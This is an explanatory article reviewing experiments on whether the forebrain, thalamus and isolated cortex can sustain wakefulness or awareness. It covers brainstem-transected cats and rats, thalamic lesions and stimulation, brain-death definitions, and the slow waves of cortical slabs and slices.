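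That makes the EEG harder to interpret, because an intact cat has fast, low-voltage waves both when awake and in REM sleep, which *Brainstem Mechanisms Generating REM Sleep* (Siegel, 2000) describes as the state of our most vivid dreams. The kittens whose eyes and pupils still followed the forebrain's rhythm therefore give better evidence of wakefulness than the EEG alone.

In these animals, the rest of the body does not show whether the forebrain is awake or asleep. Behind the cut, the kittens had their own periods of wakefulness and REM sleep, which usually did not match the forebrain's state. In *Cerveau isole and pretrigmental rats*, rats with similar cuts could walk and groom in a rudimentary way and swallow food placed in their mouths. The lower brainstem and spinal cord produced these movements, so the rats could make them while the forebrain's EEG showed sleep.

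However, the two parts of the animal were not completely independent. The kittens' forebrain and body sometimes changed state together, and the researchers suspected that chemicals in the blood had carried a signal between them. In the rats, stimulating the part of the body controlled from below the cut aroused the cortex more strongly than smells or light did. If the cut was complete, nerves could not have carried that effect, but hormones or changes in circulation might have. The brainstem may therefore still influence a forebrain that receives no nerve input from it.

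The rats also recovered much faster than most accounts of cats would suggest. They showed no waking patterns just after a midbrain cut, but most had regained a cycle of waking and sleep patterns by the second day. Part of the forebrain may be active even before then, while the cortical EEG looks like sleep. Soon after the cut, the hippocampus, a part of the forebrain involved in memory, shows almost continuous theta waves, which accompany exploration and REM sleep in intact rats.

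In some experiments, the cortex did not recover. The French physiologist Michel Jouvet reported in *Telencephalic and rhombencephalic sleep in the cat* that cats with long-standing cuts through the pons or midbrain continually produced slow waves and spindles, the short bursts of faster waves typical of light sleep. The forebrain's EEG stayed the same while the body behind the cut alternated between sleep and wakefulness.

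Differences in survival time, the height of the cut or damage to nearby blood vessels could explain why Jouvet's results conflict with Villablanca's. The positive results are still better evidence on whether a waking rhythm requires nerve signals from below the cut. If even a few forebrains recovered the rhythm after a complete cut, those signals cannot be strictly necessary. Jouvet's animals show that recovery is not guaranteed.

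### The cat cut through the middle of the pons

The slanted cut that Batini and colleagues made leaves the forebrain connected to the midbrain and a small part of the upper pons. Physiologists call this animal a pretrigeminal cat because the cut lies in front of the trigeminal nerve roots. Zernicki (1971) reports in *Pretrigeminal cat as an instrument for cerebral investigations* that the cat's forebrain is continuously awake on the day of the operation and alternates between wakefulness and sleep on the following days.

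| Cut | Brainstem tissue left attached to the forebrain | EEG at first | EEG later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midbrain, cat | At most the upper midbrain | Sleep-like | Alternates in some animals, with recovery taking up to about a month |
| Midbrain, rat | At most the upper midbrain | No waking patterns | Alternates in most animals by the second day |
| Middle of the pons, cat | Midbrain and part of the upper pons | Continuously awake | Alternates from the following days |
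| Middle of the pons, rat | Midbrain and part of the upper pons | No sleep patterns | Alternates in most animals by the second day |

The forebrain can eventually recover wakefulness after a midbrain cut and sleep after a cut through the pons. These recoveries suggest that the forebrain can switch between the two states on its own, and that the sudden loss of brainstem signals temporarily disrupts this ability.

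A pretrigeminal cat also responds to what it sees. Its eyes follow an object that moves up or down, its pupils react, and its lenses focus at different distances. It cannot look sideways, because the cells that control sideways gaze lie in the pons, behind the cut. No pain signals from the face or body reach the forebrain, so experimenters could hold the head still in a frame without anesthetizing the animal.

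These eye movements are evidence that the brain uses what reaches it, because an animal that tracks a moving object must detect it, locate it and direct a response towards it. An EEG cannot provide this evidence, since it can resemble that of a waking animal even if the brain makes no use of its input. A forebrain cut off in front of the third nerve's cells cannot move the eyes, so its failure to track an object would not show whether it saw the object.

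The cortex may have little to do with the tracking, however. *The orienting ocular-following reflex in pretrigeminal cats with lesions* (1988) reports that the eyes still followed objects after surgeons removed the visual cortex on both sides, or the area of frontal cortex that helps control eye movements. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the roof of the midbrain, controls the response. In *Single unit responses to moving spots in the superior colliculus*, researchers cut the midbrain off from the pons and forebrain but left its input from the eyes intact. Most cells in the colliculus still responded vigorously to a moving spot. Of the 70 cells tested, 48 were sensitive to its speed and 25 to its direction.

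Learning is better evidence that the forebrain was working. Zernicki reports that pretrigeminal cats easily learned to respond with their eyes to one visual stimulus and to withhold the response to another. *Instrumental ocular conditioning in acute pretrigeminal cat* (Zernicki, Michalski and colleagues, 1978) describes how earlier experimenters trained the pupils to react to a signal by pairing it with electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus. The paper also cites two groups that reported instrumental conditioning, in which an animal learns a response because of its consequences.

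Another experiment connects the tracking response more directly to the cortex. A cat that repeatedly sees the same moving object gradually stops following it with its eyes. In *Habituation of ocular following reflex requires corpus callosum for interhemispheric transfer*, Żernicki, Stasiak and Doty (1997) showed the object first to one hemisphere and then to the other. The habituation carried over only if the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two cortical hemispheres, was intact. So although the colliculus can direct the eyes without the cortex, information about what the animal has already seen travels through the cortex or its connections.

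These results make it likely that the forebrain of a pretrigeminal cat is awake and processes visual input. They are weaker evidence of experience, because people and animals can learn simple associations without being aware of them. They also cannot show whether a forebrain can work without the brainstem's arousal system, because the cut leaves part of that system attached. Midbrain cuts disconnect more of it, but they also eliminate most of the behaviour that could show what the forebrain is doing.

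### Sources of arousal above the cut

A cut through the midbrain leaves the hypothalamus attached to the cortex. The hypothalamus was the first part of the brain that researchers linked to wakefulness, after an epidemic of encephalitis lethargica that began during the First World War. Some patients slept for weeks or months. The hypothalamus contains the cells that produce orexin and histamine, so the cortex still has a source of these two neuromodulators after the cut.

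The basal forebrain can also act on the cortex directly. In one experiment that Grady and colleagues review, researchers gave mice a drug that activated only the basal forebrain cells that release GABA, a transmitter that usually inhibits other neurons. The mice stayed awake much longer than usual. Inhibiting the same cells reduced the mice's waking time by 30%. A second group, using light to activate cells, found that basal forebrain neurons releasing acetylcholine or glutamate could also wake the animals, although the first group had found no such effect.

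All these mice had an intact brainstem, so the experiments identify cells that could take over after a midbrain cut but do not show that they do. A stronger test would be to silence the hypothalamus or basal forebrain in an animal whose EEG had recovered after a cut. If the waking pattern disappeared, the silenced structure would be responsible for the recovery. This explanation is plausible because, in earlier experiments, electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain activated the EEG of comatose cats with a midbrain cut.

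Recovery may take time because surviving neurons have to adjust, often by becoming more sensitive to their remaining inputs, and because swelling around the cut has to subside. Smaller injuries to the arousal pathways can also have temporary effects. After a researcher used a toxin to destroy noradrenaline-carrying axons between the brainstem and the cortex, some rats spent only 7% of the following week in active wakefulness. They could still be roused, and the decrease was temporary.

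Surviving brainstem tissue can help in another way. In He and colleagues' rat model of brainstem stroke, scans taken early in recovery from coma showed stronger functional connections between the damaged arousal centres and several structures above them, including part of the thalamus and the basal forebrain. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the arousal network contributes to recovery. But a small stroke leaves some ascending fibres intact, so recovering from one does not require the forebrain to wake by itself.

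None of these explanations implies that the cortex can wake itself. The experiments with midbrain cuts show that a forebrain can sometimes regain a wake-like rhythm without the brainstem, most likely because other subcortical structures supply the missing arousal. They don't show whether the cortex could do the same without those structures too.

### Recovery from brainstem coma in people

Coma in people is also usually temporary. Patients who survive commonly open their eyes within weeks, even when they show no sign of awareness. Grady and colleagues compare the slow recovery of cats whose midbrains were cut with the course of patients who survive coma-causing strokes in the tegmentum of the pons and midbrain.

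Stroke patients are only partly comparable to the cats because a stroke rarely cuts every fibre at one level. Two patients with similar scans may differ in how many ascending axons survive, and axons that stopped working because of swelling or poor blood flow may recover. Recovery after a stroke could therefore depend on the forebrain's own arousal centres, on what remains of the brainstem, or on both. The cats provide clearer evidence because the experimenters made the cut themselves and could examine it afterwards.

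A patient who opens their eyes may still be in a vegetative state. A waking EEG in an isolated forebrain is just as ambiguous, and the examiner has even less behaviour to go on. Grady and colleagues call the cortical EEG an imperfect correlate of arousal, which makes it an even less direct sign of experience. The researchers who studied the kittens concluded that the forebrain can support wakefulness independently, but only hypothesized that it might support awareness.

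### When the brainstem dies before the cortex

A large bleed or a blocked artery at the back of the brain can stop the whole brainstem from working before the hemispheres fail. The arteries at the front of the neck may continue to supply the cortex. In some of these patients, doctors have recorded EEG activity or blood flow in the hemispheres after bedside tests showed no brainstem function. The activity has lasted from hours to several days.

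Like the midbrain-cut cats, these patients have forebrains that no longer receive signals from a working brainstem. But in the cats, the tissue below the cut was still alive and kept the animal breathing. A patient whose whole brainstem has failed cannot breathe without a ventilator and often has unstable blood pressure. Doctors usually withdraw ventilation after declaring death, unless the heart stops first. Recordings that last a few days cannot show whether such a forebrain would have regained a waking rhythm after a month.

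A patient with no brainstem function but a working cortex could be dead under British guidance but alive under the wording of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, the model for most American state laws. The British guidance defines death as the irreversible loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. It treats permanent loss of brainstem function as enough to establish both, so doctors need not show that the cortex is inactive. The American act requires the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem.

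Bedside tests alone would often miss the difference, because in both countries they mainly examine the brainstem. The doctor checks whether the pupils react to light, whether the patient coughs or gags, and whether rising carbon dioxide triggers a breath. An EEG or a scan of blood flow can detect remaining activity in the hemispheres, but neither can show that the patient is aware.

Part of the British definition is the claim that losing brainstem function permanently removes the capacity for consciousness. The cats' recovery suggests that a living forebrain may regain at least a wake-like EEG without the brainstem. But the animal experiments provide no evidence that such a forebrain can have experiences, which would be needed to contradict the definition.

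## Is the thalamus necessary?

After a midbrain cut, the forebrain loses the brainstem's influence but keeps its thalamus. Experimenters have also tried the reverse, destroying the thalamus and leaving the brainstem connected. If the cortex needs a thalamus to be awake, this damage alone should cause coma. It is harder to test whether the cortex needs a thalamus to have experiences, because an animal can be awake without showing whether it is aware.

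### Why the thalamus seemed indispensable

The thalamus consists of dozens of nuclei. Some carry signals from one sense to one area of cortex, as the lateral geniculate nucleus does for vision. The intralaminar nuclei, which lie in a sheet of white matter within the thalamus, have much wider connections. *The intralaminar thalamus*, a review of these nuclei as a target for brain surgery, describes inputs to them from several arousal centres in the brainstem and from the basal forebrain. They exchange signals with the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the areas at the back of the brain that combine information from different senses. These connections could allow them to spread an arousal signal across much of the cortex. Their activity also varies with alertness, attention and performance on memory tasks.

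Glenn and Steriade (1982), in *Discharge rate and excitability of cortically projecting intralaminar thalamic neurons*, recorded from 89 intralaminar neurons in cats with long-standing lesions in the pons. The axons that normally run from the damaged area through the midbrain had already degenerated, so any response to midbrain stimulation was probably due to cells in the midbrain itself. Stimulation excited 24 of the neurons after a short delay, which is evidence of a fast route from the midbrain to the intralaminar thalamus.

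The ventromedial nucleus, another part of the thalamus, contains "matrix" cells, whose axons spread over wide areas of cortex. *Medial Parabrachial Nucleus Is Essential in Controlling Wakefulness in Rats* reports that these cells are very active in wakefulness and much less active in non-REM sleep. Activating them with light quickly woke sleeping animals, and inhibiting them reduced the time the animals spent awake. The paper also reports working connections to this nucleus from the parabrachial nucleus, which lies in the part of the pons where damage can cause coma.

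Strokes also show that the inner thalamus contributes to alertness. In one group of patients with strokes near the midline of the thalamus, alertness was reduced in 92% of those with damage on both sides and 21% of those with damage on one side. Doctors rated alertness from 0 to 3 and counted any score above 0 as impaired. The figures therefore include patients who were merely drowsy, and they don't show that losing the inner thalamus causes coma.

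### Animals without a thalamus

In early experiments on cats, researchers used electric current to destroy all but the rear inner part of the thalamus. The EEG slowed, but stimulating the brainstem still produced an aroused pattern. Either the signal reached the cortex by another route, or the small remnant of thalamus was enough to carry it.

Later researchers removed that remnant too, using suction to take out the entire thalamus except for the lateral geniculate nuclei. Grady and colleagues report that these cats were awake and moving within one to three days, but that a normal wake-like EEG did not return for ten days.

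Lower structures might have produced the cats' movements during the first days, as they do in rats with midbrain cuts, so the movements alone do not show that the cortex was awake then. The later return of a wake-like EEG is better evidence about the cortex, and suggests that it can recover a waking pattern without the thalamus, although it may need time to adjust.

In 2011, Fuller and colleagues tested the same idea in rats using ibotenic acid, which, unlike suction, largely spares passing axons. The acid destroyed the thalamus except for small remnants at its sides or rear. The rats slept and stayed awake for normal amounts of time, and their EEGs were largely normal.

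The main change in the EEG was the loss of sleep spindles. Spindles depend on the reticular nucleus, a shell of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, so their absence is further evidence that the lesions had disrupted the thalamus. The researchers also measured c-Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after increased activity. The lesions had little effect on its production in the cortex during wakefulness, so the cortex was still active at the cellular level as well as in the EEG.

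Other experiments help explain how arousal signals reach the cortex without the thalamus. In rats under light urethane anesthesia, stimulating the brainstem for two seconds replaced slow waves in the cortex with faster activity. Infusing lidocaine, a local anesthetic that stops neurons from firing, into the basal forebrain greatly weakened this response. Lidocaine had only a small effect on the response when infused into the central thalamus, and no effect when infused into the reticular nucleus. A drug that blocks one type of acetylcholine receptor abolished the response, which suggests that acetylcholine from the basal forebrain is an important part of the route.

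The hypothalamus provides another arousal pathway that bypasses the thalamus. *Supramammillary glutamate neurons are a key node of the arousal system* describes classic experiments in which animals could be woken with a weaker current to the rear of the hypothalamus than to the thalamus. Stimulating the hypothalamus still woke the animals after the experimenters destroyed the thalamus.

Grady and colleagues conclude that the thalamus is not necessary for wakefulness. The evidence is strong in cats and rats, because different methods of destroying most of the thalamus gave similar results. The surviving remnants make it hard to rule out a role for every thalamic cell, but they were small and lay in different places in the two species.

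### Strokes in the human thalamus

Hindman and colleagues examined whether the same was true in people. According to a University of Iowa news release, *Study in patients challenges old pathway, suggests better targets for treating coma* (2018), they studied 33 patients with strokes involving the thalamus, mapped the damage from MRI scans, and rated each patient's alertness during the first 12 hours. Four patients were in a coma or stupor, and all four had damage that extended into the hypothalamus and brainstem. None of the patients with damage confined to the thalamus was in a coma or stupor.

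The researchers did find a link between milder loss of alertness and thalamic damage, strongest near the centromedian and parafascicular nuclei, two intralaminar nuclei towards the rear and midline of the thalamus. This agrees with the high rate of drowsiness after strokes on both sides of the inner thalamus. People who are drowsy after a thalamic stroke and people who are comatose after a larger stroke may therefore differ in where the damage is, not just in how much there is.

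The result came from only four severe cases, so it needed an independent test. Jaakkola and colleagues searched 15 years of intensive-care records at a Finnish hospital. In the four patients with lasting coma or stupor, the damage reached the brainstem. Five others recovered after doctors removed the clots from their arteries, even though later scans still showed damage in the thalamus. That remaining damage could not have been enough to keep them unconscious. The blocked arteries had probably also cut off blood to other tissue, which recovered once the blood returned.

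Of the study's 500 control patients, 39 had thalamic damage, including 22 with damage nowhere else. One of the 22 was abnormally sleepy. The researchers had selected only controls who were not comatose, so the figures cannot show how often thalamic strokes cause coma, but they show that a person can remain awake after one.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that coma after a stroke requires damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus, which means that thalamic damage alone is not enough. They seem to give the thalamus a more important role than the two smaller studies do, but like those studies, their conclusion does not imply that the thalamus is necessary for wakefulness.

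The human evidence is weaker than the animal evidence because strokes usually spare much of the thalamus. A patient who stays awake after losing part of it might depend on the rest. These studies show that many thalamic injuries do not cause coma, but not what would happen to a person who lost the whole thalamus on both sides.

Three other patients, who had damage on both sides of the inner thalamus, lay with their eyes closed for 15 to 17 hours a day. They looked asleep, but their daytime EEGs did not have the normal patterns of either non-REM or REM sleep. The damage seems to have reduced their active engagement with the world without putting them into ordinary sleep.

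Patients with agrypnia excitata lose much of their ability to sleep. The term covers several conditions that severely affect the thalamus or its connections, including fatal familial insomnia, an inherited prion disease. *Differentiating Oneiric Stupor in Agrypnia Excitata From Dreaming Disorders* reports that sleep spindles and slow-wave sleep invariably disappear. REM sleep continues because the cells in the pons that generate it are intact and their signals can bypass the thalamus. These illnesses also affect other parts of the brain, so they do not isolate the effect of thalamic damage. Still, the loss of deep sleep is hard to reconcile with the idea that the thalamus mainly turns wakefulness on.

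### Waking activity without thalamic input

The lesion studies show that an animal can stay awake without most of its thalamus, but they provide little evidence about how its cortical neurons remain active. To investigate this, Constantinople and Bruno (2011), in *Effects and mechanisms of wakefulness on local cortical networks*, recorded the voltage inside individual neurons in the rat barrel cortex, which processes touch signals from the whiskers. They recorded from the same neurons during anesthesia and after the rats woke.

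A neuron is more likely to fire when its internal voltage becomes less negative, a change called depolarization. Under anesthesia, the neurons repeatedly went through quiet periods in which they received little input from other cells. During wakefulness, these periods disappeared and every neuron the researchers examined stayed depolarized.

The cortex's waking pattern of activity could have had two causes. The waking thalamus might have sent the cortex steady excitation, or neuromodulators might have acted on the cortex directly, making its neurons better able to keep one another active. To find out which, Constantinople and Bruno first eliminated the input from the thalamus, and the waking pattern continued. They then blocked the action of noradrenaline, and the quiet periods returned although the rats were awake. Blocking acetylcholine did not have this effect.

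Isolated cortex loses both thalamic input and neuromodulators, and this experiment separates the two losses. If the same mechanism operates across the cortex, the loss of neuromodulators, especially noradrenaline, explains the sleep-like activity of isolated cortex better than the loss of the thalamus does. But the barrel cortex in these rats still received signals from other cortical areas, which had their own thalamic inputs, so the thalamus could have influenced it indirectly.

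Noradrenaline's role may also differ between areas and kinds of behaviour. In later recordings from the visual cortex of mice, acetylcholine maintained the normal pattern of voltage while the animals were still, whereas noradrenaline was needed for the additional depolarization when they ran. Mice that have never been able to make noradrenaline still spend nearly normal amounts of time awake, perhaps because their brains compensated during development. An animal can also stay awake while one part of its cortex has sleep-like pauses.

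The thalamus does affect cortical rhythms, at least when its input disappears suddenly. In cats, inactivating part of the thalamus sharply reduced slow and fast activity in the connected cortical area. Slow waves began to recover after 12 hours and had nearly recovered after 30, but faster activity had not. This fits with athalamic cats, whose wake-like EEG took ten days to return. The cortex may normally use thalamic input to produce fast activity but gradually become able to produce it with other support.

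### Stimulating the thalamus in anesthetized monkeys

Three studies show that electrically stimulating the central thalamus can partly overcome anesthesia in macaques: *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues, 2020), *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) and *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness in a nonhuman primate model* (Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues, 2022). In each study, the researchers kept giving the anesthetic during stimulation, so the animals did not wake simply because the drug had worn off.

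| Study | Site of stimulation | Pulses per second | Anesthetic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redinbaugh and colleagues | Central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei | 50 | Isoflurane or propofol | Nearby thalamic sites, and other frequencies at the same site |
| Bastos and colleagues | Central thalamus, including intralaminar nuclei | 180 | Propofol | The same animals before and after stimulation |
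| Tasserie and colleagues | Centromedian nucleus | About 130 | Propofol | Ventrolateral thalamus |

In the first study, stimulation made anesthetized monkeys open their eyes, move their faces and limbs, and react more strongly to a pinch. Simultaneous recordings from the frontal and parietal cortex showed that anesthesia had made neurons in the deep layers, which exchange signals with the central lateral nucleus, less active. Effective stimulation made their activity more like that of a waking animal and restored some of the communication between cortical layers. Stimulation worked best close to the central lateral nucleus and at 50 pulses per second.

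Bastos and colleagues found that propofol produced slow waves in the cortex and thalamus of monkeys. Stimulation woke the monkeys, reduced the slow waves and increased the neurons' firing. The behaviour and the cortical recordings therefore changed together, as in the earlier study.

Tasserie and colleagues also tried to measure more than arousal. Using fMRI, they found that stimulating the centromedian nucleus increased activity in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Resting activity shifted among a wider range of patterns, as it does in waking monkeys. The researchers then played the monkeys a repeated sequence of sounds, occasionally replacing it with a different one. Anesthesia disrupted the widespread cortical response to this change, and stimulating the centromedian nucleus restored it. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus did not wake the monkeys or restore their resting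 activity.

The response to a broken sound pattern is better evidence of awareness than open eyes, because the brain has to keep track of earlier sounds to produce it. The evidence is still indirect, because researchers regard this response as a sign of conscious processing mainly on the basis of experiments on people who could describe what they noticed, and the monkeys couldn't.

The comparisons between sites show that the effect of electric current depends on where in the thalamus it is applied. Like Moruzzi and Magoun's brainstem stimulation, they do not show that the cortex needs the stimulated structure to wake up. Basal forebrain stimulation can also arouse anesthetized rats, and hypothalamic stimulation worked in animals after experimenters had destroyed the thalamus.

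Current from an electrode in the thalamus also spreads beyond the cells that researchers want to activate. It can excite axons passing through the thalamus, and the signals can travel backwards along them to cells in the cortex or brainstem. Even a precisely placed electrode may therefore produce arousal partly through structures outside the thalamus.

To test whether the central thalamus is necessary for waking, researchers would have to silence it on both sides and see whether monkeys still woke when the anesthetic wore off. If they did not, but animals with equally large inactivations elsewhere in the thalamus did, that would be evidence that waking depends on the central thalamus. The animal lesion experiments come closer to this test than the stimulation studies do, and wakefulness survived the lesions.

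Stimulating the thalamus does not always increase wakefulness, either. Grady and colleagues describe an experiment in which activating glutamate-releasing thalamic neurons with a drug did not increase the time mice spent awake. In other experiments, activating many thalamic nuclei together increased sleep. Some neurons near the midline of the thalamus start firing just before the cortex enters an up-state in non-REM sleep. Since the same region can participate in both waking and sleep, the effect of stimulating it probably depends on which cells respond and how quickly they fire.

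The lesion and stimulation findings have led to different treatment recommendations. Aaron Boes, the neurologist who led the Iowa study with Joel Geerling, argued in the university's release that the hypothalamus or basal forebrain would be a better target for treating coma. *The intralaminar thalamus* presents the thalamus as a reasonable target because of its wide connections. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because stimulating an intact thalamus might help a patient even if people can stay awake without it.

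### What the thalamus may contribute to awareness

The lesion studies mostly measured wakefulness. Jaakkola and colleagues note that the thalamus may still matter for awareness, and the researchers at Iowa also suggest that the pathway through it might have more to do with attention and awareness. Recordings from people who can report what they see are a more direct way to test this.

*Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop* (Fang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports such recordings from five patients who already had electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex as part of treatment for severe headaches. The researchers showed them images so faint that they were close to the limit of what the patients could see, and the patients used eye movements to report whether they had seen each one. Because a patient sometimes saw one image and missed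 a very similar one, the researchers could look for brain activity that varied more with perception than with the image itself.

Activity in the intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei differed between seen and unseen images earlier and more strongly than activity in the ventral nuclei or prefrontal cortex. When patients saw an image, activity in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex briefly synchronized. The timing of this synchrony followed a slow theta rhythm in the intralaminar and medial nuclei. Fang and colleagues concluded that these nuclei act as a gate, driving the prefrontal activity that accompanies conscious perception.

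The order of events makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it. A third region might have influenced the thalamus first and the prefrontal cortex slightly later. Attention also varies from moment to moment, and greater attention could both increase thalamic activity and make a faint image easier to see. To show that the nuclei control perception, researchers would need to change the nuclei's activity and find that patients then saw more or fewer of the same images.

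Even if the thalamus does gate awareness of faint images, it might not be necessary for awareness as a whole. All the patients were awake and conscious throughout the task, including when they missed an image. The experiment tested whether they were aware of a particular image, whereas the question about isolated cortex is whether any experience is possible.

The same distinction applies to the sensory relay nuclei. If both lateral geniculate nuclei stop working, the visual cortex loses its main input from the eyes, and the person can no longer see normally but can still hear, feel and think. Damage to such a nucleus therefore removes one kind of content from experience without removing experience itself. Grady and colleagues similarly describe connections between the thalamus and cortex as important for the contents of consciousness, but the thalamus as unnecessary for wakefulness.

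In *Thalamic Contributions to the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024) propose that matrix cells in the thalamus support wakefulness and affect how easily a stimulus reaches awareness, through their exchanges with deep layers of the cortex. They propose that core cells, which connect more precisely with individual cortical areas, maintain particular contents. This could explain why stimulating the central thalamus increases general arousal, while damage to a relay nucleus affects a particular sense. However, the lesion results imply that matrix cells are not essential to wakefulness, even if they can support it.

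The division between nuclei is not exact. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, lists evidence from 52 articles on the ventral group, most of it about the ventral posterior complex, which relays touch and related sensations. Three studies linked the ventral intermediate nucleus, in the same group, to arousal or consciousness. In one, stimulating it on both sides affected how long and how well patients slept. In another, its fast activity differed between sleep and wakefulness, and in the third, its activity became less synchronized with the cortex under propofol. These findings are too few to give this nucleus the same importance as the intralaminar nuclei, and two of them are only correlations.

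No one knows whether awareness can survive without any thalamus. The Finnish patients with strokes confined to the thalamus could take part in clinical interviews and consent to join a study, which is good evidence that they were aware, but they still had much of their thalamus. Athalamic cats and rats had lost nearly all of theirs, but their sleep, movement and EEGs do not show whether they had experiences. A more informative experiment would be to train animals before the surgery to report whether they had detected a faint signal, perhaps a smell, since smells can reach the cortex without passing through the thalamus.

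Successful reports would be evidence that the cortex can support awareness without a thalamus. They would not be evidence that isolated cortex can do so, because the animals' cortex would still receive neuromodulators from the brainstem and basal forebrain.

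## What does a piece of cortex do on its own?

Physiologists can deprive cortex of both thalamic input and neuromodulators by cutting a piece of it free from everything around it, either in a living animal or in a dish. In both cases the tissue falls silent or produces slow waves like those of deep sleep. Drugs that imitate the missing neuromodulators can partly replace the slow waves with activity more like that of wakefulness.

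### Slabs in living animals

A cortical slab is a block of cortex that an experimenter has cut free at the sides and underneath but left in place in the skull, where surface blood vessels keep it alive. In 1950, Burns reported that such slabs had no spontaneous activity, and two years later another group reported epilepsy-like discharges.

In 2000, a team in Quebec published more detailed recordings from slabs in 29 anesthetized cats. The researchers pushed a curved knife through a small hole in the brain's coverings and turned it to each side, which left the surface membrane intact except where the knife went in. This isolated a block about 10 mm long, 6 mm wide and 4 to 5 mm deep. They excluded slabs that bled or swelled and later examined stained sections to check that the cuts were complete. Electrodes recorded the combined voltage of many cells inside the slab and in the intact cortex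 nearby, while fine glass pipettes recorded the voltage inside up to three neurons at once.

The intact cortex produced slow waves, as it normally does under this anesthetic, usually 0.6 to 0.9 per second. The slabs were silent most of the time. Twenty-three of them produced bursts of activity two to six times a minute, lasting about 1.5 seconds on average, with silences of up to a minute in between. The other six produced no bursts of their own, but in four of them a weak electric pulse set one off, so those four could still support an up-state.

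The slabs' neurons also had a lower resting voltage than those in intact cortex, averaging −70 millivolts instead of −62, so they were further from the level at which a neuron fires. About 39% tended to fire in rapid bursts, twice the usual share. The team attributed this increase to the loss of the steady synaptic input that cortical neurons normally receive from one another and from other parts of the brain.

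The anesthetic reached both the slab and its surroundings, so it cannot explain the difference between them. However, it makes it harder to know what an unanesthetized slab would do. One of the two drugs, xylazine, opens potassium channels, which makes neurons less excitable.

In six more cats, the team isolated a whole gyrus, a fold of the cortex, about 30 by 20 mm. This larger piece produced slow waves at a similar rate to intact cortex. It had no sleep spindles, because the cut had separated it from the thalamus.

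The effect of size follows from how a burst begins. Synapses occasionally release a little transmitter even when no neuron is firing. Each release changes the receiving neuron's voltage by about half a millivolt, which is too little to make it fire. Now and then, enough of these events coincide to open sodium channels that amplify the change. One neuron then fires and excites its neighbours, and the burst spreads through the slab at about 44 mm per second. If each of N neurons has a small, independent chance p of starting a burst at a given moment, then the chance that at least one of them does so is

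P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This chance rises with N, so larger pieces have shorter silences. The team estimated that a slab contained 10 million neurons and the isolated gyrus 100 million. Its model predicted a burst every 24 seconds in the slab, every 4.9 seconds in the gyrus and about every 2 seconds in a sheet of a billion neurons. Beyond that, extra neurons make little difference, because the random synaptic events become rarer for a second or two after each burst while the tissue recovers. The gyrus the team recorded was faster than the model predicted, with a rhythm close to that of intact cortex. The model is therefore better at explaining why larger pieces are more active than at predicting their exact rate.

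A slab's activity also depends on how long ago it was cut. *The Impact of Cortical Deafferentation on the Neocortical Slow Oscillation* (Lemieux, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports that isolating slabs in cats greatly reduced both slow and fast activity. The slow waves then recovered and continued for weeks, but the faster activity did not recover in the same way. Some of the silence in freshly cut slabs may therefore be temporary, like the coma that follows a midbrain cut. But the slabs regained a sleep rhythm, whereas some forebrains regained a waking rhythm within about a month of losing the brainstem. This fits the idea that those forebrains were woken by the hypothalamus and basal forebrain, which the slabs had also lost. The comparison is imperfect because a slab is also much smaller than a whole cortex.

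Isolated slabs of cortex can produce slow waves, but this doesn't show that cortex normally produces them alone. *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential* cites an experiment in which a drug that silenced the thalamus almost abolished the slow rhythm in individual cortical neurons of rats. In slices that contain both thalamus and cortex, up-states become rarer when researchers cut the fibres between the two.

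### Slices in a dish

A slice of cortex has no blood supply, so an artificial fluid has to provide its oxygen and glucose. In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) anesthetized and killed ferrets, removed the forebrain, and cut slices of visual cortex 0.4 mm thick. They kept the slices in oxygenated fluid slightly below body temperature and let them recover for hours before recording.

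Such slices are mostly silent in the fluid that physiologists traditionally used. In 2000, researchers found that slices of ferret cortex produced regular up-states and down-states when the salts in the fluid more closely matched those around neurons in a living brain. D'Andola and colleagues used such a fluid, with more potassium than the traditional one and half as much calcium and magnesium.

The up-states in these slices seemed to begin in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, and spread at about 10 mm per second. Drugs that block the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, stopped the up-states. Drugs that block inhibition produced epilepsy-like discharges that spread about ten times as fast. Slow waves therefore require cortical neurons to excite one another, and inhibition keeps that excitation under control.

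A slice contains far fewer neurons than a slab, yet its up-states can occur more often, so the number of neurons is only one influence on the rhythm. The Quebec team's simulations suggest that the size of random synaptic events also matters. Doubling it turned rare bursts into almost regular ones, about one every two seconds, with the same number of neurons. A fluid that makes neurons slightly more excitable could have a similar effect. *Rhythmic network activity in human brain slices* (Yang and Feldmeyer, 2026) likewise finds that the rhythms of human slices depend heavily on where the tissue came from, how researchers prepared it and how they recorded from it.

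### How an up-state starts and ends

Cortical neurons receive much of their input from other cortical neurons, so activity in a few can recruit many more. This recurrent excitation builds and maintains an up-state, but researchers disagree about what starts one. The Quebec team proposed the random release of transmitter, whereas Compte, Sanchez-Vives and colleagues (2003), in *Cellular and Network Mechanisms of Slow Oscillatory Activity*, proposed that some layer 5 neurons fire without being excited by others. When they blocked glutamate receptors in ferret slices, substantial firing continued at four of ten recording sites in that layer. Both explanations could be right, because some neurons in the slices fired between bursts, while those in the slabs did not.

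Compte and colleagues attribute the end of an up-state to a potassium current. Each time a neuron fires, sodium enters it. The accumulating sodium opens a particular kind of potassium channel, and potassium flows out, which makes the inside of the neuron more negative and the neuron less responsive to its neighbours. When enough neurons have stopped firing, recurrent excitation collapses and the network falls silent. The neurons then pump out the sodium, the potassium channels close, and another up-state can begin.

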